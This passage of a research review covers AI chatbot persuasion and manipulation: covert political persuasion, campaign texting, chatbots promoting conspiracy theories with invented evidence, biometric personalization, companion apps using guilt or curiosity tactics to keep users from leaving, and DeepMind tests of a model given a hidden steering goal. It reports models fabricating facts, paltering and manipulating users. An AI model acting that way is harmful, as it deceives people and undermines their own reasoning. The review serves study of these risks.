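The results on action give some support to the older view that psychological techniques matter, because asking for a small commitment before a larger one is a familiar sales method that doesn't depend on evidence. The results don't support psychological targeting, because nobody matched these techniques to participants' personalities. Since the strategies differed by only 7.5 points in their effect on signing, Hackenburg and colleagues suspect the main difficulty in practice is getting people to have the conversation.

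### Eight weeks of covert argument

People who use a chatbot at home choose the subject themselves. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could change their opinions anyway. Joshua Kalla, who had earlier studied campaign contact with David Broockman, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups:

- One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally.
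- Another used an unmodified chatbot.
- The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. On a two-option question about the policy, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

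This is the best evidence so far on everyday use, but it does not show that covert arguments fail to persuade the people who encounter them. The two treatments differed both in how open they were and in how much argument people received. Openness is unlikely to explain the gap, since telling participants in *Just the Facts* that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference. More probably, the covert chatbot had few chances to argue. If so, we can infer little from the small average effect about how strong each argument was, though it is still a fair measure of such a chatbot's overall effect on its users.

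The experiment also covered only one economic policy. Still, if the one-point shift is real, a company with hundreds of millions of users could decide a close election by pushing them all the same way.

### Attention as the bottleneck

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, had already argued in September that being persuasive is the "easy" part (*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, 2026). Simon thinks it is harder to get someone's attention, and harder still to change a view they already hold. Karthik Tadepalli made a similar case in November in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026). Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because the participants have volunteered for long, information-filled conversations and treat the AI as a trusted source, whereas people on the internet can ignore it.

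*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), by Zhongren Chen and colleagues, had earlier separated the question of whether people receive a message from whether they accept it. The distinction matters for cost because a chatbot's arguments may cost almost nothing, but a campaign still has to pay to find people who will read them. According to Simon, Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, including the price of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods.

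CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections using chatbots to hold text conversations with voters, find out what they care about and sometimes try to change their minds. One was the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia who described himself as "personally pretty against AI".

Few voters have replied to AI-assisted campaign texts. In the 2026 election for Wisconsin's Supreme Court, a group supporting Chris Taylor texted more than 1.1 million people with the help of an AI assistant and got just over 10,000 responses, Wisconsin Public Radio reported. That is a response rate of about 0.9%. Vector Political, an AI texting firm, had sent 2.5 million messages by July and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts, according to NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about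 political text messages using AI*. The firm also said 5% to 10% of people respond, and 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. Tadepalli, citing CBS News, gives a response rate of 1.7% for one midterm campaign.

These numbers come from campaigns and companies with an interest in making AI texting look successful, so the low rates are probably not underestimates. NPR reports that in almost all cases a human writes the first message and the AI takes over only when someone answers. Most recipients therefore never exchange messages with the AI. Jessica Alter, who runs a nonprofit that helps Democrats with digital marketing, told NPR that rescuing "channels that people already hate" is not the best use of AI.

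Suppose one person in a hundred replies, and each of them moves by 10 points, as in the paid experiments. The average shift among everyone texted is then 0.1 points, close to the 0.13 points that Kalla and Broockman found for human campaign contact late in a general election, although the scales differ.

Tadepalli also draws on the election results, which are much weaker evidence. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, about 90% of it by Republicans, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli reasons that if the ads had worked, Republicans should have beaten their polls. But the failure of AI-generated ads is weak evidence about conversations with chatbots. Polls also miss for many reasons, and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the ads. The results count against very large effects, but a four-point polling error would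 hide a shift of a tenth of a point.

Tadepalli's evidence on foreign influence operations has a similar weakness. OpenAI's first report on such operations, from 2024, covered five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread. But those operations used older models, and OpenAI could report only on the ones it had caught.

The attention argument is also weaker for people who start the conversation themselves, because no campaign has to win their attention. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that voters were turning to chatbots as nonpartisan researchers. One woman who was torn over the Los Angeles mayoral primary asked Claude, which advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass. Her conversation was closer to the open one in Kalla's experiment than to the covert ones, though she had asked for advice and, as far as the report shows, nobody had instructed Claude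 to favor a candidate.

AI systems may also get better at winning attention. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organization Forethought, agrees that AI's advantage in experiments probably doesn't carry over outside the lab. But Linch counts capturing attention and building relationships as persuasive abilities. An experiment that assigns people to a 14-minute conversation with a stranger tests neither. Some companion apps already use emotional appeals to keep users talking.

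## The case that manipulation risks are still understated

Researchers who still worry about manipulation mostly accept the results of the 2025 experiments but disagree about what follows from them. Some point out that the claims a chatbot makes can be false or chosen to mislead. Others think the chatbots had too little personal information, and too little time with each person, to show what manipulation could achieve. Still others worry less about political opinions than about emotional dependence on companion apps, or about manipulative tactics that do harm even when nobody changes their mind.

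### False and misleading facts

Inventing evidence counts as manipulation under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, so the finding that chatbots persuade through information doesn't rule manipulation out.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested how well chatbots can spread false beliefs. Thomas Costello had led the 2024 study in which a chatbot weakened belief in conspiracy theories. The 2026 paper reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory. An AI fact-checker rated 91% of the theories false.

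The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o. The fourth used newer models with their normal safeguards, but the instructions permitted them to invent evidence.

| Chatbot | Change in belief after arguing for the theory | Change after arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
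| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

In the first two experiments, GPT-4o promoted the theories about as effectively as it debunked them. Costello and colleagues conclude that this kind of persuasion is "truth-blind from the receiver's side", because people can't check claims during a conversation. But OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, usually argued against the theory even when told to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points.

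The accuracy instruction is the main reason for optimism. It cut the effect of promoting a theory by more than half and did little to weaken debunking. Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the chatbot failed to argue for the theory and often argued against it. But even when it did argue for the theory, it had only 64% of the standard model's effect.

This seems to conflict with the British finding that inaccurate claims add nothing to persuasion. The choice of topic probably explains the difference. Policy questions usually have plenty of true facts on both sides, so a chatbot has little need to invent any, but the most convincing evidence for a false theory may have to be made up. The accuracy instruction barely changed the average number of relevant factual claims per conversation, which went from 12.6 to 12.0. This average covers both directions of argument,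 but it suggests that the content of the claims matters as well as their number.

The instruction shows that a company can make its chatbot less useful for spreading falsehoods. It does not protect against someone who controls the instructions and wants to mislead people, and three of the four newer models complied with such instructions. It also does not stop a chatbot from misleading people with true statements, a practice called paltering. Belief rose by 11.5 points even in the most accurate quarter of the standard model's conversations promoting a theory.

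Two other results are more encouraging. When a second chatbot corrected the false claims immediately, belief fell below its starting level, although people misled outside an experiment would rarely be corrected so quickly. Participants in the last experiment also wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. Debunking reduced the share who would post in support of the theory by 24 percentage points. The three models that promoted theories raised that share by only 4 to 9 points, and none of those increases was statistically significant. People seem to be more careful about what they repeat in public than about what they believe.

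### Thin profiles and short conversations

Jacob Teeny, who studies marketing at Northwestern University, and Sandra Matz, who led the Facebook advertising experiments, think researchers have tested personalization with the wrong data. In 2024 they responded to Hackenburg and Margetts's finding that political messages tailored by GPT-4 were no more persuasive than generic ones. That study tailored messages to ten "simple sociodemographics", such as age and party, but Teeny and Matz thought it needed "rich psychological characteristics". *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) summarizes the reasoning that tailoring a message to a trait shouldn't persuade people who don't attach much psychological weight to that trait.

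In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed that their result was not conclusive and that richer data or better models might give a different one. But they found it odd to call the result expected, since decades of research show that party, race, age and gender shape political attitudes. Campaigns also have this information about voters but rarely have personality scores.

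They added that some of the studies on the other side had not directly measured attitude change. One was the 2024 study of psychologically matched messages by Matz, Teeny and colleagues, which had 1,788 participants. Its measures included how persuasive people judged a message to be and how much they would pay or donate. These measures are reasonable for marketing, but people can rate a message as persuasive without changing their minds.

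Chatbots may soon provide the missing data. In Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), Teeny says that people confide in chatbots, so their chat histories reveal private thoughts and feelings. A chatbot could also draw out information that would help someone target its users. Teeny focuses on marketing but extends the argument to politics. He says the hyper-personalized future "is not here yet". *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion* (2026), his review with Matz, proposes sorting studies by the kind of data they use, how complex the tailoring is and how the message reaches people. That would make it easier to see whether the null results come mostly from studies with limited data.

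*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most striking test with richer data. Participants wore virtual-reality headsets that measured their heart rate and pupil size while a chatbot argued against their opinions. In some conversations the chatbot received these measurements, and at first nobody told the participants. People moved toward the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements and 12 of 46 without them. On a seven-point scale, the measurements were associated with an extra shift of 0.57 points (95% interval 0.06 to 1.07).

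Only 24 people took part, however, and when the chatbot received the measurements, it was also told to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. In that condition it asked fewer questions and made more statements. That more assertive style might have had the same effect without any data from the body.

Other experiments in 2026 give personalization less support:

- Yazan and colleagues had 407 people consider a fictional flood-defense budget and then talk with an assistant that argued against the experts. Explaining the arguments in terms of a person's work or hobbies made them less persuasive, and so did a warm tone. The two together did no better than a neutral, untailored assistant.
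- *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that personalized appeals raised more in donations than generic ones in one study but not in another. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. An inaccurate profile can therefore be worse than none, which would have been a problem for Cambridge Analytica.

Neither experiment used the intimate data that Teeny and Matz have in mind, and neither did the large British study of 2025. Its researchers trained models to personalize and still gained less than half a point on average, so clumsy prompting can't explain the small effect. But they gave the models only a person's demographics, politics and stated views. The study is strong evidence about what campaigns can do with the data they have now, but much weaker evidence about what a company could do with a year of someone's conversations.

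Personalization is also hard to separate from familiarity. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to discuss relationship problems with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some chatbots remembered earlier conversations, some had a summary of a long personal questionnaire, and some had no personal information. How close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated contact than on personalization, though personalization did affect how they sought advice and shared information. The study lasted only five days and did not try to change political opinions, but it suggests that a chatbot might gain influence over time without knowing much about the user.

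### Relationships and emotion

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, and most make more money when people stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how these chatbots respond when someone tries to leave. They collected 1,200 replies to a goodbye, 200 from each of six apps, using GPT-4o to simulate a user who chatted for four exchanges and then said they were leaving.

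In the five apps not designed for mental health, 37% of the replies used at least one manipulative tactic. The rate ranged from 13.5% at Chai to 59% at PolyBuzz. The tactics included complaining that the user was leaving too soon, claiming to need the user, hinting at a secret, and describing physically holding the user back. Flourish, a wellness app run as a public benefit corporation, used none of these tactics, so a companion app can evidently work without them.

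The researchers then tested the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a neutral reply or a manipulative one. After a neutral reply, people stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.2 more messages on average. When the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The plea "I exist solely for you" had the weakest effect of the five tactics, at 42 seconds and 0.9 messages.

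Curiosity and anger explained much of the extra engagement, while guilt and enjoyment explained none of it. Many people stayed to be polite or to object. Of a sample of people who sent another message, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. In a further experiment, the curiosity tactic, which hinted at a secret, worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15, so it didn't depend on a close relationship. People who read a sample exchange were more likely to say they would quit the app after a needy or coercive reply, but not after the curiosity tactic.

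These experiments measured time, messages and words, not beliefs. Staying another minute to hear a chatbot's secret is very different from changing one's mind about a tax. The petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues showed that what changes people's opinions isn't necessarily what changes their behavior. In the goodbye experiments, researchers told participants to say goodbye, so participants may have been less determined to leave than people closing an app on their own.

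Still, the result bears on one of the main reasons for doubting AI persuasion, that campaigns struggle to get people's attention. A companion app already has its users' attention, and these tactics hold it longer. De Freitas and colleagues did not test whether a companion could use the extra time to change a user's views.

Accounts from regular users suggest that the emotional pull can be much stronger than in a 15-minute experiment. In interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), people described companions that tried to deepen the relationship and claimed it was real. One woman's romance began after her companion ended an essay by thanking its "human partner". Another user had decided to delete the app, but the farewell conversation made her "second-guess everything". Interviews can show that such things happen, but not how often.

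The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of AI's "superhuman persuasion" in 2023* (2025) argues that Altman's prediction had already come true, in that a chatbot can influence people without being clever because it is always available and almost always agrees. The article cites the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who warns that chatbots can act as "confirmers of false beliefs" for isolated people. It also describes lawsuits by parents whose teenage sons killed themselves after intense involvement with chatbots. OpenAI, the defendant in one of them, denies responsibility. Østergaard is concerned about beliefs as well as time spent, but his concern is that chatbots strengthen what a vulnerable person already thinks, whereas the political experiments measured whether a chatbot could move people toward a position it had been assigned.

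In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, an episode of the podcast Conversations with Tyler recorded in October 2025, Altman called chatbot-related psychosis "a very tiny thing, but not a zero thing". He found it scarier that AI models might "accidentally take over the world". In this scenario, most of the world talks to a model that keeps learning from those conversations and gradually convinces everyone of something, without anyone misusing it and without the model having a plan. He thought this possibility got far less attention than deliberate misuse or an AI that intentionally seizes power.

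The host, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that in his experience as a professor people are hard to persuade. Altman said he hoped Cowen was right. Altman was talking about future systems and offered no evidence, but Kalla's eight-week experiment comes close to testing his worry. Its chatbot shifted opinion by about one percentage point, which supports Cowen's view about individuals. But Altman's worry depends on almost everyone shifting slightly in the same direction, and an experiment on a few thousand people can't show how such shifts would build up over years.

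### Manipulation that changes nobody's mind

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind argue in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that manipulation is wrong even when it fails, because it tries to get around a person's ability to reason. They call this "process harm" and distinguish it from "outcome harm", which occurs when manipulation succeeds and leaves the person worse off. Two of them, Canfer Akbulut and Seliem El-Sayed, also worked on the 2024 paper that defined manipulation. Their argument concerns current models and covers both politics and consumer advice.

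Researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The participants considered a public policy, an investment or a dietary supplement. Some read one-sided information on cards, while others talked with the model, which had a hidden goal of steering them toward one option. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics in half of these conversations and not to deceive anyone in the rest.

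Another AI model then searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and disparaging an outside group. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies when the researchers had asked for manipulation and in 8.8% when they had not, so a model used to persuade people will sometimes manipulate them without being told to.

More manipulation did not reliably mean more influence. Both versions of the chatbot changed more minds on policy than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other, even though one used manipulative tactics more than three times as often. The instruction to manipulate did strengthen existing views about investments and lead more people to switch their preferred supplement. It did not make people significantly more likely to act in any of the three areas, for example by signing a petition or giving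 up part of their bonus.

Results varied by tactic. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations containing appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when the model disparaged others or made them doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations. A chatbot may use guilt when someone is already resisting, which would make guilt look less effective than it is. But the result for guilt is consistent with the farewell experiments, where guilt explained none of the extra engagement.

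Overall, the study supports the view that emotional pressure adds little to a chatbot's ability to persuade. It doesn't show that manipulation in general adds little, because the eight tactics did not include false or misleading statements of fact, which made the difference in the conspiracy experiments.

If process harm matters in itself, the 8.8% figure is a problem whether or not anyone was persuaded. The EU's AI Act is narrower. As Akbulut and colleagues note, it prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The researchers have a practical reason to count attempts anyway, because before release a company can observe what a model does but not the damage it will do later.

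### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind decided

The two companies drew different conclusions about whether persuasion belongs among the most serious risks. In April 2025, OpenAI removed it from the categories tracked under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. The revised framework focused on harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

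By contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, describes the new threshold as covering models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behavior in ways that could lead to severe harm. In March 2026 the company still called the threshold "exploratory".

Both companies were concerned with severe harm, so they differed mainly on whether to test for persuasion before release or control it afterwards. OpenAI's approach suits political misuse, where there is a campaign or a government to catch, better than Altman's own scenario, in which nobody is misusing anything. DeepMind's approach could reveal a dangerous model earlier, but its study shows that testing is difficult. Success in one subject did not predict success in another, and people in India often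 responded differently from those in Britain and the United States. The researchers also couldn't ethically cause severe harm to measure it. King says the company is looking for ethical ways to test manipulation of deeply held personal beliefs, and plans to study audio, video and images next.
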